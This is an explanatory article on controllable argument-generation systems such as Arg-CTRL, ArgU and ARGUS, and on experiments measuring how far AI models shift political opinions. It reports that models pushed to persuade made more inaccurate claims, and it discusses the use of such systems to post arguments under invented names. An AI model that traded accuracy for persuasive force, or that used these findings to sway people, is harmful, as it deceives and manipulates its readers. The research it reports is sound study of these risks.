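# Controllable argument generation: its use to bias debate and spread disinformation, and its use to counter bias and widen discussion

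## How a text generator is told what to argue

In controllable argument generation, a user chooses an argument's topic, side and often its main consideration, and a program writes the argument. Arg-CTRL, an early system, takes these choices as a short string of words. Given "nuclear energy CON waste", it writes a sentence that uses waste as a reason to oppose nuclear power, for example that reactors leave behind material that stays radioactive for thousands of years. Changing CON to PRO makes it write a sentence about waste that supports nuclear power. *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2021) gives an example of the PRO output, which claims that only spent fuel rods would be left over, and that these are not very radioactive and are suitable for reprocessing.

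An argument is a statement that gives a reason or evidence for or against a position on a topic. Its stance is the side it takes on that topic, pro or con. Its aspect is the consideration it rests on. The aspect of both sentences above is waste, but it could have been cost or the risk of accidents. The string the user types is a control code, which comes before the text and specifies the topic, stance and aspect for the model to write about.

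The two codes differ by only one word, and either sentence takes the user the same skill, time and money to get. This makes argument generation a clear case of dual use, meaning that the technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A campaigner could generate several hundred CON sentences and post them under invented names. A teacher whose class has heard only the case against nuclear power could generate PRO sentences and hand them out. Schiller and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of use in the ethics statement at the end of their paper.

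Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. A control code sets a sentence's subject and side but not whether it is true, so it does not determine which of these will result. Arg-CTRL's sentence about spent fuel rods gets a fact wrong, since the rods are intensely radioactive. A student who repeats it in good faith is trying to persuade, while a lobbyist who posts it knowing it is false is spreading disinformation.

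### Predicting the next word under a condition

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text, given the words so far. (Strictly it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In symbols this is

p(next word | previous words),

where the vertical bar reads "given". Multiplying these probabilities from the first word to the last yields the probability of a whole text x of n words:

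p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the texts in the training data as probable as possible. To write something new, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

A user of such a model can steer it only through the opening words, and an opening is a loose sort of steering. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, added a second thing to condition on. Their model, which they built at the software company Salesforce, learns

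p(next word | previous words, control code).

The small change to training is to put a code at the start of every sequence of text. As the model learns to predict the words, it also learns which words tend to follow each code.

An example with invented figures shows why this gives control. Suppose the word "manageable" follows the opening "Nuclear waste is" with probability 0.30 in sentences for nuclear energy and 0.02 in sentences against. If the opening is equally common on both sides of the training data, a model without codes gives "manageable" the average probability, 0.16, and may produce a sentence on either side each time it runs. A model with codes gives the word a probability of 0.30 after PRO and 0.02 after CON. The code also shifts the probabilities of later words, and these small shifts add up to a sentence that is firmly on one side.

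CTRL has 1.63 billion parameters, and Keskar and colleagues trained it on 140 gigabytes of text. Their codes took almost no work to create, because they came from labels already attached to the text: the name of the website, the section of the discussion site Reddit, the star rating of an Amazon review. Given the opening words "A knife", CTRL produced a scene with a scream in it when the code was "Horror", and a customer's verdict that the knife "does the job well", with a rating of 4.0, when the code was "Reviews". Web addresses also worked as codes. Keskar and colleagues made up three addresses for nonexistent CNN articles about a meeting between the US president and the British prime minister. The addresses were identical except for the year, and CTRL wrote about Bush for 2007, Obama for 2014 and Trump for 2018.

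The association between code and text can also run backwards. Given a sentence, CTRL can rank the sources most likely to contain it, using

p(code | text) ∝ p(text | code) · p(code).

CTRL ranked the Reddit sections on unpopular opinions, conspiracies and science as the three most likely sources of "Global warming is a lie." The science section is on the list because people there discuss the claim, often to reject it. Keskar and colleagues state that the model learns only which language goes with which source and does not distinguish true associations from false ones. An argument generator built on CTRL has the same limitation.

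The output also depends on how the program uses the probabilities to pick each word. Always taking the most probable word makes models repeat themselves, and picking at random according to the probabilities introduces errors. Keskar and colleagues stayed close to the first method, but their program lowers the score of any word it has already used by a factor of about 1.2 before taking the top one. Arg-CTRL uses the same rule.

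### How Arg-CTRL was built

CTRL saved work by using labels that already existed, but arguments have no such labels. Web pages don't come labeled "nuclear energy CON waste", so Schiller and colleagues had to produce the labels themselves, which took up most of their work.

The researchers began with two collections of text: a July 2016 copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with 331 million documents, and 2.5 billion Reddit comments from December 2012 to May 2019. From each they retrieved up to 1.5 million documents on each of eight topics: abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. They split the documents into sentences and removed duplicates and any sentence that lacked a word for its topic.

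Two existing classifiers then sorted the remaining sentences, one separating arguments from non-arguments and the other labeling the arguments pro or con. Neither was very accurate, with F1 scores of 0.74 and 0.77. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Some sentences therefore entered the training data with the wrong stance, and a generator trained on them learns the mistake.

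Detecting aspects required a new dataset. Two annotators first marked the aspects in 800 sentences freely, but they agreed poorly on where an aspect starts and stops (0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give). To make the task easier, Schiller and colleagues trained a model on those 800 sentences to propose a ranked list of phrases of one to four words, then asked eight crowdworkers per sentence to choose from the list. Agreement between the crowd and a group of experts was 0.67. The process produced 5,032 arguments with their aspects marked, and the researchers used these to train the detector that they ran over the millions of remaining sentences. The detector reached an F1 of about 0.70 on topics that were not in its training data.

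The marked sentences show what people argue about. The preprint of *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) lists the most common aspects for nuclear energy as cost, accident, waste, risk and "dangerous". The list for school uniforms starts with bullying and individuality, and the list for the minimum wage starts with poverty. "Dangerous" occurs in all eight topics, and cost, life, risk and safety each occur in seven.

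Every sentence was labeled with a topic, stance and aspect, and all sentences with the same three labels went into one training document. For example, arguments about waste were split into one document against nuclear energy and another for it. Word forms such as "cost" and "costs" counted as one aspect. Each document had to contain between 15 and 1,500 arguments, which kept rare aspects from adding noise and common ones from dominating. Each side of each topic contributed at most 100,000 sentences, 1.6 million in all.

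Schiller and colleagues then fine-tuned CTRL, continuing its training on the new documents with the control code at the start of every sequence. They did this once with the Common Crawl sentences and once with the Reddit sentences. Each run took about five days on a single graphics processor, a modest amount of computing even by 2021 standards. To generate text, a user enters a control code and the model continues from it. At first the outputs tended to open with a sentence fragment, because the model continued the code as if it were the start of a sentence. Adding a full stop or colon after the code fixed this.

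### What the tests found in 2021

Schiller and colleagues generated 7,991 arguments and ran several tests on them. The results show what a small specialised model could do five years ago, but the test designs are still useful for understanding what "control" means.

The most direct test was whether the requested aspect appeared in the output. A program searched each generated sentence for the aspect, its synonyms and its other word forms, and found it in 79% of sentences from the Reddit model and 74% of those from the Common Crawl model. For comparison, the researchers trained another model on the same kind of sentences without sorting them by aspect, so its training codes contained only topics and stances. When they gave that model codes that included an aspect, the aspect appeared in 8% of the outputs, although every aspect they requested occurred somewhere in its training data. This gap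 leaves little doubt that sorting by aspect produced the control. However, the test only checks for words, and a sentence can mention an aspect such as waste without basing its argument on it.

The generator also does not check that its output takes the requested side. Several sample outputs in the paper's appendix argue for the opposite one. A request for sentences in favour of the death penalty on the aspect "save" returned a call to abolish it, arguing that only abolition can ensure that no innocent person is executed. A request for support of gun control on the aspect "homicides" returned praise for defensive gun use, with a statistic and a footnote number that referred to no footnote. Schiller and colleagues give no overall rate for such reversals. Errors by the stance classifier are a likely cause, as is the large overlap in vocabulary between supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

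Two language-processing researchers who had no part in the project compared 100 pairs of sentences. Each pair argued the same side of the same topic, with one sentence generated by Arg-CTRL and the other taken from the debate websites procon.org or idebate.org. The researchers judged 83% of the generated sentences fluent. They found the generated sentence more convincing in 29% of pairs and equally convincing in 4%, so it at least matched the human one in a third of pairs. That was a respectable score for 2021, since editors had selected and polished the human arguments. However, the result depends on the judgment of two people. They agreed on which sentence was more convincing in only 62% of cases, a level that statisticians class as "fair" after allowing for chance.

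The generated arguments did better on an automatic measure. Schiller and colleagues trained a model to predict whether people would recommend an argument for use in a speech, using about 30,000 arguments for which other researchers had collected such judgements. The model gave the Common Crawl outputs an average of 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for human-written arguments and 0.71 for the Reddit outputs. Its predictions correlate only moderately with human ratings (0.52), and it does not assess whether an argument is true. It gave one of its highest scores, 0.99, to a sentence claiming that abortion raises the risk of breast cancer by half, an increase that large epidemiological studies have not found.

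Schiller and colleagues also checked that the system was not copying its training data. They compared each output with the most similar training sentence. The longest run of words the two shared averaged about a tenth of the text and consisted mostly of words like "the" and "of". The researchers also measured how closely the outputs matched arguments from the debate websites on the same topic, stance and aspect, and did the same for human-written sentences retrieved from the training data. The retrieved sentences matched slightly better. Arg-CTRL therefore reworded roughly the same content that a good search of its sources would have found.

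Outside its eight topics the system was useless. A code with an unfamiliar topic produced nonsensical repetitions of the code.

### Keeping the aspect and flipping the stance

Schiller and colleagues use a definition from earlier work, in which a counter-argument discusses the same aspect as the original argument but takes the opposite side. A system with codes for stance and aspect can therefore write counter-arguments without further training, and without the collection of arguments paired with rebuttals that other systems of the time required.

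The procedure is to run the aspect detector over the argument and enter each aspect it finds into a new code with the stance reversed. Schiller and colleagues tried it on two arguments they wrote by hand. One was that nuclear energy produces waste that stays radioactive for thousands of years and pollutes the environment, and the other was that school uniforms are expensive and affect the pupil's individuality.

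| Aspect detected | New control code | Gist of the output |
|---|---|---|
| waste | nuclear energy PRO waste | Only spent fuel rods remain; they are not very radioactive and can be reprocessed |
| radioactive | nuclear energy PRO radioactive | The radioactivity is no problem, because it decays in about 300 years |
| environment | nuclear energy PRO environment | The waste is in safe storage that protects people and nature for thousands of years |
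| expensive | school uniforms PRO expensive | A uniform costs little more than an ordinary shirt and shorts |
| individuality | school uniforms PRO individuality | A uniform fosters an environment where students can express their own style without being judged |

Each reply addresses the same point as the original argument, and a reader can see which word prompted it. This transparency was presented as the method's main advantage. But the model wrote each reply separately, with no memory of the others, and a debater who used both the second and third rows would contradict themselves. In the second row the waste is harmless after three centuries, while in the third it needs guarding for thousands of years. The demonstration consists of these two cases, with no measurement of how often the method works or how well it does against a practised opponent.

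Someone who wants to see the other side of an argument would follow the same three steps as someone who wants to bury that argument under replies.

### Control over reasoning

Arg-CTRL lets its user choose what an argument is about but not the pattern of reasoning it uses. The same consideration can support a conclusion through its consequences, through a principle, or through the word of an expert. Philosophers call these patterns argument schemes, and one of them, Douglas Walton, catalogued about sixty. *ArgU* (Saha and Srihari, 2023) made the scheme a control code, using six of Walton's patterns, including "from consequence", "from source authority" and "rule or principle".

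ArgU takes as input a topic, a few facts or concepts, a stance and a scheme. One version first produces a template with gaps, such as "[A] is a violation of [B]", then fills the gaps and smooths the result into a sentence. In the notation used earlier, it learns p(template | facts, codes) and then p(argument | template, facts, codes). Saha and Srihari gave it the concepts "human rights around the world" and "mandatory death sentence". Under the scheme "rule or principle", it wrote for the PRO side that mandatory death sentences do not violate human rights and for the CON side that they do. Under "source authority", also for the CON side, it wrote that human rights advocates have long wanted them abolished. Changing the scheme therefore changes the kind of appeal made with the same concepts, and a reader who is unmoved by a principle may defer to an expert.

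To train their model, Saha and Srihari assembled 69,428 arguments, the great majority of them from sentences that Schiller and colleagues had gathered two years earlier for Arg-CTRL. They used the data to add a kind of control that Schiller's team had not planned. Models did most of the labelling. Human judges would have found it hard as well, since an evaluator tested on 30 arguments chose the same scheme as the existing label only 53% of the time.

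Two evaluators rated 50 sets of outputs. Most versions scored at least 4.9 out of 5 for fluency. With codes for both stance and scheme, the output argued the requested side in about 80% of cases and followed the requested scheme in 83%. Without the stance code, the share arguing the requested side fell to 65%. In one failure, ArgU was asked to argue for abortion rights from the concepts "reproductive health and rights advocates" and "stop people from having abortions", and it wrote that banning abortion is an important step toward reproductive rights. Saha and Srihari suspect that the model had learned to associate the CON side with negation, and so treated a positive-sounding sentence as PRO whatever it contained.

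The ArgU paper calls its system a factual generator, meaning that the output sticks to the facts it receives. Evaluators scored it 3.9 out of 5 on this. Whether those facts are true depends on whoever supplies them. ArgU covers six topics, all among the eight that Arg-CTRL covers.

### Control over the reader it is written for

Persuasion depends on the audience, but neither Arg-CTRL nor ArgU takes any input describing it. *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) presents a generator designed around the audience. The system uses a chain of instructions to an existing general-purpose model instead of trained codes. Its user supplies a proposition and a stance, either support or refute.

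Five modules run in order. The first analyses the proposition, searches the web if it needs background, and lists the claims, hidden assumptions and gaps. The second describes the audience, which is assumed to hold the opposite view. Hu calls this module a Theory-of-Mind reasoner, after the psychological term for working out what other people believe and want. The third plans the argument as two to four subtopics. Each subtopic has a main mode of appeal (logic, emotion, credibility or evidence), key claims, evidence to look up, and the objection the audience will probably raise. The fourth writes the text. The fifth scores the draft, has its weakest parts revised, and keeps the highest-scoring version.

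The audience description is the new part. For an argument against the proposition "Hate speech is free speech", the module listed the emotional triggers of people who agree with it: fear of government censorship, frustration with political correctness, pride in constitutional principles, and worry about slippery slopes. It listed their claims, with the belief or fear behind each. It also proposed ways round their resistance, such as presenting limits on hate speech as protection for a more robust freedom of speech. The audience description also affects the finished text. For the proposition that autonomous cars have safety algorithms, the module predicted that sceptics would regard "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase, so the plan defined the term before bringing in automatic braking and test results.

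Hu compared ARGUS with simpler methods, including a single instruction to the same underlying model, using three underlying models and 30 propositions from each of three collections. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, judged the arguments in pairs, and ARGUS won between 58% and 89% of its comparisons. The margins were smaller when the judge played a sceptical reader and rated how persuasive each text was from 1 to 10. With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, ARGUS averaged 7.75 and the single instruction 7.35. Three students ranked the arguments on 30 propositions and ranked ARGUS best overall, though their rankings agreed only weakly.

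It is not certain how much of this comes from modelling the reader. When Hu removed the modules one at a time, the final revision stage mattered most, then the plan, and the audience description mattered less than either. A model generates this description of what an opponent thinks, and Hu did not check it against real opponents. Hu also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, leaving that for later work. Hu acknowledges that a system that tailors arguments to a target's beliefs and emotional triggers can be used to manipulate as readily as to teach, and is easier to use for manipulation than one that does not.

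### A plain instruction to a general model

The single instruction that served as Hu's point of comparison is the way most people would now go about it. In a current general-purpose model the user's request occupies the position that the control code had in CTRL:

p(next word | previous words, instruction).

Arg-CTRL accepted a topic from a list of eight, a stance, and an aspect from its training data, and returned a sentence, whereas an instruction can include anything the user can put into words. "Write 300 words against nuclear energy, on waste only, for a retired engineer who distrusts the government" sets the topic, stance and aspect, as well as the length and the reader. Another clause could ask for an appeal to authority, as in ArgU. Nobody has to collect or label sentences first, and the topic can be one that entered the news yesterday, if the user pastes in an article about it.

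Requests in this form can also be written for opposing sides, and the AI company Anthropic has built a test that sends a model both versions of the same political request. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of "Argue why the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare" and the same sentence with "weakens". Changing the verb switches the side to be argued, as PRO and CON did in Arg-CTRL. A grader then compares the answers for depth and engagement, to catch a model that writes three solid paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

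By November 2025 most leading models scored well on Anthropic's test of even-handedness. According to Fortune (2025), the scores were 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 94% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Claude also seldom refused to argue either side. Anthropic designed the test and had a model in it, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the results clearly show that these models will write for whichever side the user names. Llama's lower score suggests that users of a general model may get a strong case for one side and a weak one for the other without knowing it. Users of Arg-CTRL had less reason to worry about this because Schiller and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of arguments for and against, an assurance that users of general models lack.

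Specialised training still helps with some argument tasks. *ArgBench* (2026) brings together 46 existing tasks that involve finding, judging, reasoning about and writing arguments, and reports results for five families of models. Larger models generally did better, and judging the quality of an argument remained the hardest skill. On some tasks, including one writing task where people checked the outputs by hand, models still needed task-specific fine-tuning to do their best. Someone who wants thousands of arguments in one fixed format may still have a reason to train a model for it, as Schiller and colleagues did, but prompting an existing model is enough to get a competent case for one side of a question.

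## How persuasive machine-written arguments are

The people who compared Arg-CTRL's sentences with human ones, and those who ranked the output of ARGUS, were rating quality. A reader can think an argument is well made without changing their mind. To test whether machine-written arguments persuade people, researchers have to measure opinions before and after people read the arguments. Schiller and colleagues did not do this for Arg-CTRL. Most of the evidence on persuasion comes from general-purpose models, usually in conversation with the person they are meant to persuade.

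### Measuring a change of mind

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a procedure that is typical of this research. Participants rated their agreement with three statements of a political opinion from 0 to 100, which gave a score for their attitude. A computer then assigned them at random either to a conversation with an AI model that argued for the opinion or to a control group that had no such conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is

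average attitude afterwards in the persuasion group − average attitude afterwards in the control group,

in percentage points. Suppose, with invented figures, that both groups start at 45, and that the persuasion group ends at 56 and the control group at 47. The effect is 9 points and not 11, because 2 points of the change happened without any persuasion.

Such drift is common. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a control group of people who believed in a conspiracy theory chatted with an AI about firefighters, medical care, or cats and dogs, and their belief in the theory still fell by 1.4 points. Random assignment deals with this problem because both groups should drift by about the same amount.

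An average effect of 9 points could mean that everyone moved 9 points or that one person in ten moved 90. It is not the percentage of people who changed their minds, so some researchers also count the people who cross from opposing a policy to supporting it.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Participants' conversations with 19 models covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers also had a model extract 466,769 checkable claims from the persuading models' messages and rate the accuracy of each using web searches. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is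 perfect).

The table gives the effect of each change they made to the persuader, in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in a model's initial training | +1.6 | Larger models were more accurate when later training was the same |
| A newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 against August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
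| Sending the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Information about the person | +0.4 | – |

A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. The two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were about equally large but differed in their post-training. The gap in persuasiveness between them was bigger than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues predict a model would gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

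The researchers also post-trained models themselves. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not produce a clear gain.

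Personalisation did little to make the arguments more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the person's initial attitude and reasons, and in later experiments their age, gender, education and politics as well, but no version added more than a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results give some reason to doubt that the audience description in ARGUS would have much effect on real readers, although Hu's module analyses an opponent's beliefs in more detail than these experiments did.

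Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain "be as persuasive as you can". Instructions taken from the psychology of persuasion did less well, and two of them, deep canvassing and moral reframing, did worse than the plain one. In deep canvassing, the persuader first draws out the other person's views. Moral reframing ties the position to values the person already holds.

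Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, but the share fell as persuasiveness rose. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers then selected the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model, training and instructions used. These conversations shifted opinions by an average of 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The models made 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

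False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. He suggests in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) that a model pushed to make more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones.

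### AI against human persuaders

These experiments compared models with each other, so they don't show how well a good human persuader would have done. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 participants chatted by text with a partner without being told whether it was a person or a model, and a control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy positions. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were told to use facts.

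The human persuaders had strong reasons to try. All except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the ten positions themselves. Each debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
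| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

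The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only a point, which may be due to chance. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was below the models' average of 13.9 in the two experiments with debaters and laypeople.

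The gap is also large in the share of people who changed sides. Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI. Human persuaders converted 24% to 34%, depending on the group.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the models replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. To see whether this difference explained the result, Hackenburg and colleagues tested a version of the AI that waited 92 seconds on average and wrote about 55 words. It tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about ±1.7. Its conversations had as many turns as those of the unrestricted AI, so the unrestricted AI's advantage did not come from keeping people talking for more turns.

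The restricted AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those with a higher claim density (more checkable claims per conversation) moved opinions further. Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If accuracy were what persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have accounted for more of the variation than claim density.

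The participants could barely tell which persuaders were misleading them, which gives persuaders little reason to avoid false claims. How strongly participants felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

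The R² of 0.89 deserves some caution, however, because it describes 13 group averages, and nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. The restricted AI was both slower and briefer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of speed from that of length. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why more claims would persuade. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to a given person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Their data do not distinguish between these explanations. Long, fast replies may also give people less opportunity to think of objections.

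One of their own results doesn't fit the claim-counting account well. Their figures imply that the debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching and between four and five afterwards. The restricted AI made 12 but did no better than the coached debaters. The debaters therefore seem to have been more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose their points better or because something in their manner helped.

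Experiments by other researchers had similar results. When Costello and colleagues told a model to argue against conspiracy beliefs without facts or reasoning, its effect fell from 10.9 points to 3.8. When they told it to be brief, it wrote half as much and made a third fewer claims, but its effect did not fall detectably, though their test could have missed a loss of less than about 6 points. The effect depended heavily on the use of facts, but perhaps much less on how many the model gave.

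Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave newer models the same instruction to use facts, with 19,145 participants across the experiments. They measured the rise in the share of people who took the model's side. In the second experiment, the instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 to 20 percentage points and cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. In the first, it had cut GPT-4.1's effect by a smaller amount. Averaged over all the models, it made no difference. Conversations that cited the most sources and numbers were no more persuasive than the others, but those that urged the person to take a concrete step were. The experiments did not assign these features at random, so the link between urging action and persuasion could arise because models suggest action to people who already seem to be changing their minds.

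Counting claims also leaves out what people think of the source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment that used ChatGPT to try to correct people's misconceptions about economics. The model was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased.

Chatbots are making more claims per message in any case. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment that reused an instruction and 60 of the issues from the 2025 research. Its chatbot made 2.0 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.7 in the earlier work, probably because the model was newer.

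### One message or a conversation

Arg-CTRL writes single sentences, and posting them in a comment section may not start a conversation. The evidence on single messages is therefore closer to the use Schiller and colleagues had in mind than the evidence on conversations is.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven earlier studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared arguments by a model with arguments by people. Most of the comparisons used a single message. Overall, models and people persuaded about equally well, with a difference of 0.02 on Hedges' g. This measure expresses a difference as a fraction of the normal spread of people's answers, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small. A difference near zero does not mean that neither had an effect.

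Their search ended in May 2025, and many of the studies used GPT-3 or GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Results also varied a good deal between studies, which the overall result doesn't show. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for the model and the subject, models did much worse relative to human persuaders in single messages than in conversations. But they estimated five adjustments from only 12 results, which is too many for the figure to be very reliable. Without the adjustments, there was no clear difference between single messages and conversations.

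Direct comparisons between single messages and conversations are more informative. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. The message alone would therefore have moved people by about 7 points. Part of the advantage may come from the amount of material rather than the exchange, because a 200-word message has little room for evidence. Costello and colleagues found a smaller gap for conspiracy beliefs, where one tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a conversation. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction. A single generated argument can evidently persuade, and a conversation is probably somewhat more persuasive.

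Campaigns, too, rely mostly on one-way messages, as advertisements. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested how conversations with a chatbot affected voters in a real election. Before the 2024 presidential election, they recruited 2,306 Americans and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), each conversation had three rounds of messages, and the chatbots were instructed to be respectful, keep to facts and take account of the voter's stated preferences.

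The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. According to Waldron, the larger effect was about four times that of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The researchers repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland before national elections in 2025, and chatbots there moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had probably already heard most of what there was to say about Harris and Trump. Talking about policy worked better than talking about personality, and a model that could not use facts was far less persuasive. In all three countries, the chatbots for right-wing candidates made more false claims than those for left-wing ones.

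Comparing a new experiment with old advertisements is risky because the participants and settings differ. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem on one issue by showing some of their participants a campaign video. The video raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with AI raised it by 20.3 points. The video lasted at most a minute, while the typical conversation had seven turns, so the video may have been more persuasive per minute.

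### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to act, for example by voting, signing a petition or donating. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether conversations with AI models could get British participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The petitions covered subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

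A strategy's effect on attitudes was a poor predictor of its effect on signatures. Among eight strategies in the second experiment, supplying information about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign (16.2 points). A mixture of all the strategies produced the most signatures (23.7 points). This may be partly because attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A high claim density may therefore help to win over opponents but do little to mobilise supporters.

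In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and had a model or a canvasser ask for some of it for Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by 7 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. The researchers had instructed the model to explain what a donation achieves, an approach they took from the work on petitions. However, people part easily with a pound they have just received, so the result may not carry over to a monthly payment or a vote.

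### How long the effect lasts

Most of the change in people's views fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Lin's team found that about a third remained after the same period.

In September 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues wrote to their participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the policies a second time, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over people was down to 1.5 points. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and the researchers did not detect that those who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser gave more of it than the control group.

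The small remainder shows that some participants had changed their opinion and were not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A shift of 1.9 points could matter in a close vote if a campaign reached enough people. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every day might meet the argument again before the effect wears off, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations increase the effect.

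### Paid participants, strangers and text

All of these experiments paid people to take part. Participants in the contest with human persuaders spent a median of 14 minutes on each conversation about policy, and few people would give a campaign's chatbot that much attention without being paid. People who dislike such conversations also don't sign up for studies of them. The cost of getting people's attention can cancel much of AI's advantage. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter with AI would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching them, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is too small to transform campaigning, though the models have improved since.

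The human persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, so the experiments do not show that an AI would beat a friend or a family doctor, who starts with a trust that canvassers and chatbots lack. The persuaders also had to type, and the contest rules barred them from pasting in prepared text or writing while they waited for a reply. These rules may have widened the AI's lead, which seems to depend on how fast it can deliver material. Speech would narrow the difference in speed and add tone of voice and, face to face, the persuader's presence.

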